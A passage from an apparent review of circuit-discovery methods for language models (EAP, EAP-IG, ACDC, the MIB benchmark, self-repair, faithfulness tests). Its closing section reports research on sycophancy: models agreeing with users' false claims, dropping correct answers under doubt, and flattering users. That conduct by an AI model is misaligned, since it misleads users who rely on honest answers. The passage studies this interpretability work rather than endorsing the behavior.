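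The weakness is the assumption of a constant rate. Suppose an edge carries a single number, 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. At the original value the gradient is 0.1, but on average between the two values it is 0.8:

estimate from the original gradient: (0 − 2) × 0.1 = −0.2

estimate from the average gradient: (0 − 2) × 0.8 = −1.6

EAP would give this edge the first score and probably discard it, although cutting it lowers the measure by 1.6. The measure has leveled off near the edge's original value, so only a large change to that value affects it much. Attention heads can behave this way. Once a head gives nearly all its attention to "Mary", slightly strengthening or weakening its input makes almost no difference, but removing the input may shift its attention elsewhere.

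### Averaging the gradient along the path

Hanna and colleagues borrowed a remedy from an older technique, integrated gradients, which researchers use to find out which words of an input matter. Their method, EAP-IG, takes the gradient at several points between the contrasting prompt and the original and averages the results:

EAP-IG score = (z′ − z) · (1/m) × Σ ∂M/∂v at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m

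Here x and x′ are the token vectors of the original and contrasting prompts, and m is the number of steps. The model can process the midpoint between the vectors for a sentence about John and those for one about Sally, even though no sentence lies halfway between them. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough.

Suppose the gradient for the edge above rises steadily from 0.1 at the original value to 1.5 at the contrasting one. Taking five steps gives gradients of 1.22, 0.94, 0.66, 0.38 and 0.10, which average 0.66 and produce an estimate of −1.32. This falls short of −1.6 but is much closer than −0.2. In a real model the estimate is rougher, because blending the prompts changes every signal at once, while cutting the edge changes only one.

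Averaging gradients over blended inputs also lets EAP-IG use the KL divergence, which EAP cannot. Before any cut, the model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value. The gradient at a minimum is zero, so EAP would score every edge zero. EAP-IG avoids this because its blended inputs lie away from the minimum.

Bends in the curve also suggest a direct correction. If δ is the change in an activation, g the gradient and H the curvature, then

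effect of the change ≈ g·δ + ½ × δᵀHδ

For the edge in the example, the curvature is −0.7, and the formula gives −0.2 + ½ × (−0.7) × 4 = −1.6. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, applied this correction to components and found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a change, rather than from the component's own curvature. When they corrected MLP units using only the units' own curvature, the errors exceeded 750%, which was worse than making no correction. They also divide the size of the second term by that of the first to flag estimates that should be checked. A ratio near 1 is already a warning, and the example edge has a ratio of 7.

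The costs compare as follows for each pair of prompts.

| Method | Passes through the model | In GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting each edge separately | One forward pass per edge | About 32,000 |
| ACDC | Up to one forward pass per edge | Up to about 32,000 |
| EAP | Two forward, one backward | 3 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | About one forward and one backward per step | About a dozen |

ACDC tries each edge once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. This is slower than the exponential growth Syed and colleagues describe, but it still makes ACDC impractical for large models. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit research, recommends EAP-IG as the default.

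### Keeping edges and testing the circuit

After scoring every edge, the researcher chooses which to keep. Ranking edges by the absolute value of their scores keeps those that oppose the behavior, such as edges from the negative name movers. If the researcher instead ranks edges from most to least helpful, the circuit leaves out the opposing ones and may do the task better than the whole model. A circuit meant to explain the model's behavior should include them, because they affect the model's answer.

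Hanna and colleagues also delete any component left with no incoming or no outgoing edges, since it can't contribute. Then they run the original prompt with everything outside the circuit overwritten. Each component receives

input = Σ z over edges in the circuit + Σ z′ over all other edges

The values z′ come from a stored run on the contrasting prompt, while the values z come from the current run and so already reflect any ablation upstream. If the circuit is missing an early link, everything that depends on that link is disrupted too.

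Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, write the two tests side by side:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − contrasting) / (original − contrasting)

necessity = (original − circuit ablated) / (original − contrasting)

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 on the original prompts and 0 on the contrasting ones. With only the circuit intact it is 3.4, and with only the circuit ablated it is 0.2. Then

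faithfulness = (3.4 − 0) / (4.0 − 0) = 85%

necessity = (4.0 − 0.2) / (4.0 − 0) = 95%

Both are good scores, and 85% is also the threshold Hanna and colleagues set for calling a circuit faithful. They wanted to reach it with 1% to 2% of the edges. Faithfulness and necessity scores can differ completely. For example, either input to an OR gate is 100% faithful alone and 0% necessary.

### Recovering circuits that people had already found

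The early papers mostly graded their algorithms by how closely their results matched circuits found by hand. The usual measure, the AUC, is roughly the chance that an edge from the known circuit ranks above an edge from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that ACDC had an AUC of 0.87 on the indirect-object circuit, 0.98 on the docstring circuit, and 0.85 on the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

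These results depended heavily on the output measure. When ACDC was run on the logit difference instead of the full set of probabilities, its AUC on the indirect-object circuit fell to 0.59. With a comparable measure on the greater-than task, it fell to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. When ACDC uses the logit difference, it treats a cut that raises that difference as harmless, so it removed the negative name movers at every threshold.

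EAP then did better than ACDC on two of the three circuits, with a tiny fraction of the computation. That was surprising, because EAP only approximates the effects of the cuts that ACDC makes. When Syed and colleagues compared the two on the docstring task, EAP's scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects of single cuts, and they tended to be about double those effects. EAP evidently ranked edges much better than it estimated their effects. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone.

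*IBCircuit* (2026) describes a method that recovers the components of the indirect-object circuit better than ACDC, but ACDC still does better on the greater-than task.

A high AUC means only that an algorithm's results match the circuit people drew, which may be wrong. For example, the discoverers of the docstring circuit had suggested which 37 edges mattered but had no software to test them. When the ACDC researchers ran those edges alone, the logit difference was −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the whole model, so on average the circuit gave a wrong answer a higher logit than the right one. ACDC's 34-edge circuit closely matched the 37-edge one and scored −1.7.

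Hanna and colleagues therefore graded circuits by faithfulness, on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"), EAP's circuits preserved none of the model's performance until they had 1,000 edges. One reason was that EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, which is essential to this task. EAP-IG scored that edge highly. Its circuits were also more faithful than EAP's by at least 0.2 at every size when the model had to name the country of a given capital.

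EAP-IG did less well on the indirect-object task. Both gradient methods stalled at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits built from the true effect of each cut soon passed 0.8. EAP-IG's estimates were not consistently closer to the true effects than EAP's, but they followed those effects more closely in relative terms. EAP-IG was also better at picking out the top few dozen edges, which matter most in a small circuit.

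### The MIB benchmark

By 2025 there were many methods for finding circuits, and nearly every paper tested its method differently. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) set common tasks, prompts and contrasting prompts for four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and grade-school science questions.

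MIB scores a method over a range of circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well. CMD, the circuit–model distance, penalizes any departure from the model's own score, in either direction, so lower is better. The MIB team also trained a model to use an indirect-object circuit that they had designed, which removes any doubt about the right answer. For that model the score is again an AUC.

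| How the method scores edges | GPT-2 small, names (CMD) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names (CMD) | Llama-3.1 8B, names (CMD) | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions (CMD) | Planted circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| By cutting each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | Too costly | Too costly | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
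| EAP-IG, blending activations instead of inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

EAP-IG performed best on average across all the tasks and both scores, though plain EAP was often just as good. Methods that scored whole components did much worse, because including a component means including all of its edges.

The oddest row is the one for actual cuts, which ranked edges worse than chance on the planted circuit even though they should be the gold standard. One explanation from Mueller and colleagues is that they ran the method on fewer prompts because it is so slow. They also note that it tests each edge with all the others in place, which may not predict what happens when many edges are cut at once. Worm biologists had the same problem when they killed neurons one at a time.

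The CMD scores can be very low even though circuits stall at a faithfulness of 0.6, partly because CMD weights each percentage point of circuit size equally. Circuits with less than 5% of the edges therefore get only a twentieth of the total weight. If a method's circuits stayed at 0.6 up to that size and were perfect from there on, its CMD would be 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. Small circuits are the ones that matter for localizing a behavior, but their faithfulness has little effect on CMD.

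### The newest entries

In a public competition on MIB later in 2025, three teams submitted eight methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that most of the gains came from refining EAP-IG rather than replacing it. One team averaged the scores from EAP, two forms of EAP-IG and a learned mask, which raised CPR for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team noticed that an edge could help on some prompts and hurt on others, and dropped edges whose scores had an unstable sign. Its circuits were often slightly closer to the model, but for Llama on multiple-choice questions its CMD was worse, at 0.45 against 0.14 for EAP-IG.

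*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger improvement by training the scores directly instead of estimating the effect of each cut. At each training step, the method picks a circuit size k at random, lets roughly the k highest-scoring edges carry their original values, and pushes the rest toward their contrasting values. It then adjusts the scores to improve the model's answer. Because k keeps changing, one set of scores has to work for both small and large circuits, with each circuit nested inside the next like a Russian doll. The method ranked first on MIB's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

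A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would have a CPR of 1. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits favor the right answer several times more strongly than the model does. Arora and colleagues point out that the logit difference has no upper limit, so an excess at one size can hide a failure at another, and that large circuits dominate the score. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because faithfulness must reach 1 once the circuit contains everything. Their method still did well on a separate measure that gives small circuits more weight and counts only whether the circuit favors the right answer.

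*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two scores can favor different methods. Its method learns which *sets* of components do the most damage when ablated together, starting with large sets and shrinking them. On MIB's public test data, it beat Matryoshka's published circuits on CMD, necessity and specificity, which subtracts the average damage that the same ablation does to other tasks. Matryoshka had the higher CPR, though much of it came from overshoot.

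Vaidyanathan and colleagues also retested the name movers in GPT-2 small. When they ablated one group at a time, the backup name movers looked more important than the main ones, with an effect of 0.74 against 0.14. The main heads scored low because the backups compensated when the main heads were ablated. They then repeated the test while holding some of the later components at their original values, so that those components could not respond to the ablation. The main name movers now had an effect of 1.16, and the backups 0.60.

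## How stable and complete the circuits found are

### Self-repair

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model partly compensate for an ablated part. Going by the figures from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' retest, this compensation had hidden almost nine-tenths of the main name movers' effect.

The same effect occurs beyond those heads. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer at a time while a model recalled facts, and found that another attention layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a practice that switches off random units during training and could otherwise have explained the redundancy.

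Self-repair can happen without a backup component. McGrath and colleagues also found late MLP layers that lower the logit of whichever token the model currently ranks highest. Suppose some heads raise the right answer's logit by 3, and a late MLP subtracts a third of whatever they add, leaving 2. Removing the heads then lowers the logit by 2 instead of 3, although no other component has taken over their job.

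*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the effect by comparing what a head contributes directly with what the model loses without it:

self-repair = head's direct effect on the logit + change in the logit when the head is ablated

If a head adds 2 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5, self-repair is 1.5. Many heads in the later layers of models of different sizes and families showed some self-repair, though imperfect, on the tokens where they mattered most. Self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no attention head or MLP after them. The only step left before the model computes its logits is a normalization that rescales the residual stream, so the rescaling presumably does some of the repair.

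Whether a complete circuit should include the backups depends on what the circuit is for. An explanation of how the model normally picks "Mary" can leave them out, but anyone trying to stop a model from doing something needs to include them, because they may start working as soon as the main parts are gone. Scores computed on the intact model are likely to miss the backups.

### How the test changes the score

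Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared how seven earlier studies had tested their circuits and found that no two had used the same procedure. To see how much this mattered, they took the indirect-object circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found by hand and changed only the test. In the original test, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

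| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of whole components | Much higher |
| Replace outputs with values from one contrasting prompt instead of an average over many | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Average over more contrasting prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that mention the repeated name first | Higher |
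| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as edges at specific token positions, so cutting edges at specific positions is the test that best matches their proposal. This test gave a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did. If Wang and colleagues had used it, they might have added or removed edges and reached a different explanation.

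The last row is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 0.5:

average first: (3.0 + 0.5) / (4.0 + 0.1) = 85%

divide first: (75% + 500%) / 2 = 288%

The second prompt ruins the average because the model barely favors either name there, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. Miller and colleagues saw individual prompts score tens of thousands of percent and took this as a sign that the circuit fails on many examples. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), however, found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the most extreme scores came from prompts on which the model showed almost no preference, and that the plain gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. The outliers are therefore weak evidence against the circuit, although they make the score for any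 single prompt nearly useless. On one prompt, the score's distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 when the circuit had 31 edges and rose to around 80 as the circuit grew.

The kind of ablation also helps define the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from code instead of trained, so they knew exactly what program it ran. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only information about position, which is the same in every prompt. Replacing the edge's value with one from a contrasting prompt therefore changes nothing, and the edge does not belong in the circuit, whereas replacing it with zero destroys the information, so the edge does belong. Three search algorithms had seemed to make mistakes on this network, but only because the answer key was based on zero ablation while the algorithms used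 contrasting prompts. With a matching key, none of the three made any mistakes.

For a trained model, the choice of replacement values can determine whether a circuit works at all. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task in which the model reads a string of unrelated words, then the start of the same string again, and has to supply the word that came next. With values from contrasting prompts, the circuits of the three largest models were right 88% to 96% of the time. With zeros, their accuracy fell to near chance. Averages gave intermediate results, with accuracies of 14% to 68% across the five models.

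They also measured the effect of keeping every edge that leaves a component in the circuit, as many studies do, instead of only the edges the algorithm selected. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of one set of edges by 85 percentage points. A circuit can thus look nearly complete because of edges that the algorithm didn't select.

### Different edges, same mechanism?

If two searches return different edges, the model may have two mechanisms, or the two sets of edges may be different descriptions of one mechanism. Researchers usually compare circuits by their overlap, which is the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. It ranges from 0 to 1.

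Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether overlap can settle the question. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data and made copying prompts from each band, plus a mixed set. They drew three samples of prompts for each of these five conditions and ran ACDC, which cuts edges one at a time, on every sample in each of the five models, producing 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by 0.366 on average, only slightly less than the 0.385 for circuits from two samples of the same band. The low overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

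A circuit found on one sample did almost exactly as well on another sample from the same band. By two other tests, the bands share one mechanism. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuit helped with other bands' words 81% to 97% as much as with words from their own band. When the researchers moved the model's internal state at the final position from a rare-word prompt to a common-word prompt, or the reverse, the output followed the transplanted state at least 94% of the time in the four larger models.

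In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, while those common to at least three recovered about 99%. This suggests that the searches may disagree because several routes can do the same job. Each search would then keep some routes and discard others, so the few edges that every search keeps might not form a complete route.

To check that the procedure would not always find a single mechanism, the team trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. The models had to either copy from the prompt or ignore it and look up a memorized answer. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used attention heads for copying and MLPs for the lookup. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can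 therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

Part of the instability comes from how algorithms score edges. EAP-IG averages gradients along a path between two prompts and assumes that an edge's signal moves equally far in each step. Wu and colleagues modified it to multiply each gradient by how far the signal moves in that step. Circuits from fresh samples of prompts then overlapped as much as before or more. The choice of algorithm also matters. On the copying task, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's gave the right answer at most 15% of the time in the four larger models, even though EAP-IG had the best average on the MIB benchmark.

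Rewording a prompt is a harsher change than varying word frequency, which leaves the sentence pattern the same. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. In one case, a circuit that should have pushed the model toward plural verbs pushed it toward singular ones on a sentence with a different structure. Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can express a task in endless ways.

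Their main evidence is overlap, though, and the copying results show that overlap can be badly misleading. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested transfer more directly in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, difficulty or subject matter but keeping the relation between question and answer. They then found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants, in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

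| Result for a pair of variants | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 |
| Only one of the two circuits does | 86 |
| Neither does | 7 |

The middle row is ambiguous because one circuit may contain the other's mechanism plus something extra. Only the seven pairs in the last row are strong evidence for two mechanisms. Still, the losses in faithfulness could be large. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and must say what a given box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

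Median overlap differed little between the groups: 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way, and 0.45 for those that did not transfer. The copying circuits in the largest Pythia model overlapped less than any of these medians and still did the same job.

A high faithfulness score also does not show that there is only one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task in equal parts and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as circuits found for each task alone. But the circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the edges in the mixed circuit came from one or both of the separate circuits, so the search had merged two mechanisms. Anyone who collects examples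 under a broad label could merge mechanisms in the same way by accident.

### A small core inside a large circuit

A large circuit can still contain a few edges that are essential to the behavior. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studies how models anticipate whether the next noun will be animate. "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a person, such as an engineer, while "The bridge was flooded by the" should be followed by something like a storm. Each sentence serves as the contrast for the other. Because neither has a single right answer, the metric is the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns.

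The team used EAP-IG on four models. For each model, they kept only the sentence pairs it handled correctly, roughly half. They looked for the smallest circuit with at least 85% faithfulness. Then they restored the whole model and cut only the 20 highest-scoring edges. As a control, they cut other sets of 20 from the top 200 edges.

| Model | Edges in the sufficient circuit | Faithfulness after cutting the top 20 | After cutting the most damaging other 20 |
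|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.014 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.031 | 0.741 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.056 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.015 | 0.583 |

Twenty edges account for more than 90% of the effect when cut, but preserving 85% of it takes thousands in the three newer models. These numbers are compatible because necessity and sufficiency measure different things. Imagine that information about the verb enters the network through one edge and then spreads over 100 parallel routes, each adding 0.01 to the score:

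score = e × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀₀)

Here e is 1 if the entry edge is intact and 0 if it is cut, and each r is 0.01 if its route is intact and 0 if it is cut. Cutting the entry edge brings the score to zero, while cutting any 20 routes leaves 80% of it, so the necessary core is the entry edge alone. A sufficient circuit that preserves 85% of the score needs 86 edges, made up of the entry edge and 85 routes.

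The edge from the input to the first MLP layer has one of the highest scores in each model. That layer adds little directly to the preference for animate or inanimate nouns, which comes mostly from later MLPs. It seems to prepare verb information that many later components use.

So the 20 edges are a bottleneck rather than the place where the model represents animacy. A bottleneck is necessary for everything that passes through it, just as killing the PLM cells in a worm's tail abolishes the response to tail touch, although those cells can't move the worm by themselves. The 20 edges may not be specific to animacy either. Hanna and colleagues found that the edge from the input to the first MLP is essential for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, so cutting it probably damages many abilities. Punzo and colleagues didn't test this in their controls, which cut different edges but measured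 the same ability.

They also looked for backup circuits by deleting the top 20 edges and searching again. The best circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.056. This is weaker evidence against backups than it seems, because keeping every edge outside the core had already given a faithfulness of 0.014 to 0.056, so there was little left to find. If all routes pass through the same entry point, removing it disables the backups too.

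The large circuits were stable when the team repeated the search with different sentence pairs, but less so when the task changed. On passive sentences from an existing test set, three of the four circuits still mostly favored people, but Qwen's did so only 33% of the time, compared with 84% for the full model. When the team also replaced the common nouns with names of people, places and organizations, all four circuits failed. GPT-2's favored a person's name in 5% of cases, compared with 86% for the full model.

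Even the size of the circuit depended on the list of answers. A new search on the original sentences, with names instead of common nouns as the answers, reached the 85% threshold in Llama with 1,358 edges instead of 16,806. Nearly all of the 1,358 were also in the larger circuit. The full model presumably uses much of the same information in both cases, so a claim that a behavior needs thousands of edges holds only for a particular way of scoring that behavior.

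### Training a model to use fewer edges

Instead of searching harder, one can change the model so that there is less to find. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts with every edge in place and adds a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights that modifies a model while its original weights stay fixed. Each round has four steps:

1. Score the remaining edges with a form of EAP-IG.
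2. Cut the lowest-scoring 30%, replacing their values with those from a contrasting prompt.
3. Train the adapter so that the model's predictions through the remaining edges match those of the original model.
4. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task stays within five percentage points of the full model's and the model's predictions of other text get no more than 5% worse. Otherwise, undo the round and try a smaller cut.

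The adapter learns to match the original model's whole distribution of predictions, not just the right answers. If it learned only the answers, it could make the model do the task in a new way through the remaining edges.

Senthil Kumar tried this on four narrow behaviors in eight models of up to 4 billion parameters. The behaviors were the indirect-object task, subject–verb agreement, copying a repeated sequence and completing Python documentation. The resulting circuits had between 3 and 1,976 edges. In 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behavior, they were smaller than the circuits EAP-IG found in the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average and 316 at most. The reduction was about 18-fold for indirect objects and copying, 5-fold for agreement and under 3-fold for documentation. In GPT-2, the agreement circuit was larger, with 453 edges compared with 240.

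Several controls help explain the gain. The same search without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 combinations, so changing the weights matters. Training the adapter without cutting any edges left the behavior as spread out as before. For the smallest circuits, those with 16 edges or fewer, median accuracy was 97% after gradual pruning but only 3% after cutting straight to the final number of edges and then training. Condensing the indirect-object task made its circuit 16 times smaller but did not shrink the circuits for the other three tasks.

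A circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 possible subsets, few enough to test them all, which is infeasible for large circuits. Of the 19 circuits that Senthil Kumar tested this way, 11 contained no smaller circuit that still worked. The other eight had unnecessary edges, and one had 12 edges when 3 were enough. In every circuit where he ablated all pairs of edges, including circuits with only three edges, some pairs had a joint effect that differed from the sum of the two edges' separate effects.

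The method made predictions of ordinary Wikipedia text about 9% worse, more than the 5% limit set for the text used during training. Counting edges ignores the computation inside each component and the adapter, so a three-edge circuit may still involve a lot of computation. Gradual pruning also doesn't always find the smallest circuit. A rival method that trained the adapter and chose the edges together failed in 20 of the 32 combinations, but five of its 12 successes were smaller than the circuits gradual pruning found.

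A condensed circuit is part of the modified model, so it may not describe the original, but the evidence is encouraging. EAP-IG circuits from the original model typically contained all the edges of the condensed circuit, which suggests that training concentrated the behavior in edges the original model already used. The condensed circuits chose the same answer as the original model on about 96% of test prompts. They also predicted the original model's mistakes better than unmodified circuits of the same size in 10 of the 11 cases where Senthil Kumar could compare them.

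But a circuit can match a model's outputs without matching its mechanisms. In GPT-2, the condensed version of the indirect-object circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had named. It keeps all three main name movers but drops three of the eight backups. That makes it easier to read but less complete, because the model still has those backups.

Senthil Kumar also tested Wang and colleagues' explanation. If the S-inhibition heads carry the information about which name to avoid, swapping that information between prompts should flip the answer. The swap flipped the answer in 93% of cases in the condensed model but only 64.5% in the original, so the explanation fits the condensed model better than the one it was written for. Training probably weakened other routes that still influence the original's answer, and an engineer would also have to cut those routes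 to remove a behavior from the original.

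## Attempts to localize sycophancy

The circuits described so far perform tasks with one correct next token, such as "Mary". A sycophantic reply can run to several paragraphs, and careful readers may disagree about whether it is sycophantic. Before looking for a circuit, researchers need prompts that elicit the behavior and a metric for it. They have made very different choices about both.

### What the experiments measure

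| Form of sycophancy | What the model reads | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Caving to a wrong answer | A question, then "I believe the answer is (B)" | How often the model switches to B |
| Caving to doubt | "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" after its own correct answer | How often it drops the correct answer |
| Adopting an opinion | A strong view on a matter with no correct answer | How often it endorses the view |
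| Flattery | Any question | How often the reply praises the user |
| Sycophancy on instruction | An instruction to be sycophantic, then a question | A score from 0 to 100 from another model |

A model that agrees that 18 − 12 = 5 because it can't subtract is wrong but not sycophantic. For the first two forms, researchers therefore usually keep only questions the model answers correctly when nobody offers an opinion. Sycophancy on instruction has no answer key, so the score depends on what the grading model is told to look for. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu told their grader to look for excessive agreement, praise and validation, so their score combines several rows of the table.

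### One behavior or several?

If these forms shared a mechanism, it would matter little which one a researcher chose. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested this for three behaviors: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. For each behavior they computed a direction in the model's activation space:

w = average of h when the behavior is present − average of h when it is absent

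Here h is the residual-stream vector at the end of a sentence. The cosine between two directions measures how similar they are, with 1 meaning identical and 0 meaning perpendicular. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 it was about 0.07, though the two directions moved somewhat closer again after layer 30. The praise direction's cosine with each of them stayed below 0.2. The early layers seem to represent agreement in general, while later layers seem to separate agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones.

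They then steered the model by adding a multiple of w to the residual stream as the model wrote. Steering toward false agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and the most affected other behavior by only 1.0 point. Steering was less selective in other tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9. On harder questions about popular misconceptions, steering false agreement changed it 4.5 times as much as the most affected other behavior.

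Other researchers had already steered "sycophancy" successfully as a single trait, which is consistent with false agreement and praise having separate directions. If false agreement lies along (1, 0) and praise along (0, 1), examples that mix the two give a direction near (1, 1), and steering along it changes both.

Whether different forms of sycophancy share a representation also depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared giving in on facts with adopting opinions, using probes (simple classifiers that read a trait from activations) trained on one form and tested on the other. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on facts scored an AUC of 0.91 on opinions, close to the 0.93 of a probe trained on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding scores were 0.61 and 0.92. The steering directions for the two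 forms had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, steering with two separate directions cut opinion sycophancy to 7%, while a single combined direction reduced it only to 14% before the replies became too poor to count.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by motive instead. They told a Gemma 2 model to agree out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict, and ran each persona on 948 situations. Adding eight directions per persona to a neutral run reproduced 86% of the behavioral shift for warmth, 98% for approval-seeking and 40% for conflict avoidance. Yet removing the same directions from a sycophantic run had less than 7% of the effect of erasing the layer's entire state. Jain and colleagues interpret this as redundancy, as in an OR gate. But this is a demanding comparison, because erasing a layer's entire state disrupts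 far more than sycophancy.

Separate directions can come from the same circuit, since one attention head can write different vectors on different prompts. The three personas used largely the same heads. Researchers have to trace the connections between the model's components to find out which ones produce a direction and which respond to it.

### Splitting the computation at a direction

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 28 layers. They paired each question with two instructions, one calling for a sycophantic answer and one against it. The average difference in activations between the two, scaled to length 1, gave a direction v. The model's position along that direction is a single number, the coordinate:

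z = v · h

They divided the search for a circuit at this number:

instruction and question → *reconstruction circuit* → z → *transmission circuit* → reply

The reconstruction circuit contains the edges that compute the coordinate z, and the transmission circuit contains the later edges that carry its effect to the output. Both circuits were searched for with EAP-IG and tested for faithfulness and necessity. The division matters because steering starts partway through the model, so someone who changes z at layer 20 can learn a lot about later layers without learning what sets z when nobody intervenes.

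They steered the model with two directions, one from the end of the prompt at layer 15 and one averaged over the response at layer 20. On 300 questions not used to find the directions, steering along the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap in sycophancy scores between the two instructions, steering along the response direction closed 21.0%, and steering along both closed 74.9%.

The effect of steering turned out to be easy to trace. A stronger form of steering at layer 20, which also altered the prompt, needed only 2,998 of the 70,157 later edges, with a faithfulness of 91.6% and a necessity of 99.7%. The grader's scores on 64 questions agree:

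| Run | Average sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 80.2 |
| Steering through all edges | 38.7 |
| Steering through the circuit only | 39.4 |
| Steering through random edges only | 79.7 |
| Steering through everything except the circuit | 80.0 |
| Steering through everything except the random edges | 37.0 |

Circuit results are rarely clearer than this. The circuit accounts for nearly all of the effect, the rest of the model accounts for almost none of it, and a random set of the same size accounts for none.

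The coordinate itself was harder to rebuild. For comparison, the team ran the same kind of search on refusal, the model's tendency to decline harmful requests. There, 699 of 260,956 edges rebuilt the coordinate at layer 15 with 98.8% faithfulness. The prompt coordinate for sycophancy at the same layer took 16,451 edges. For the response coordinate, the largest circuit they tried had 14,656 of 471,191 edges and reached 77.1% faithfulness, below the usual threshold of 85%.

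These counts include only edges on an unbroken path from the input to the coordinate. Without that restriction, 3,000 edges were enough to rebuild either sycophancy coordinate almost completely. But many of those edges feed directly into the coordinate, so their values already contain the results of earlier computation.

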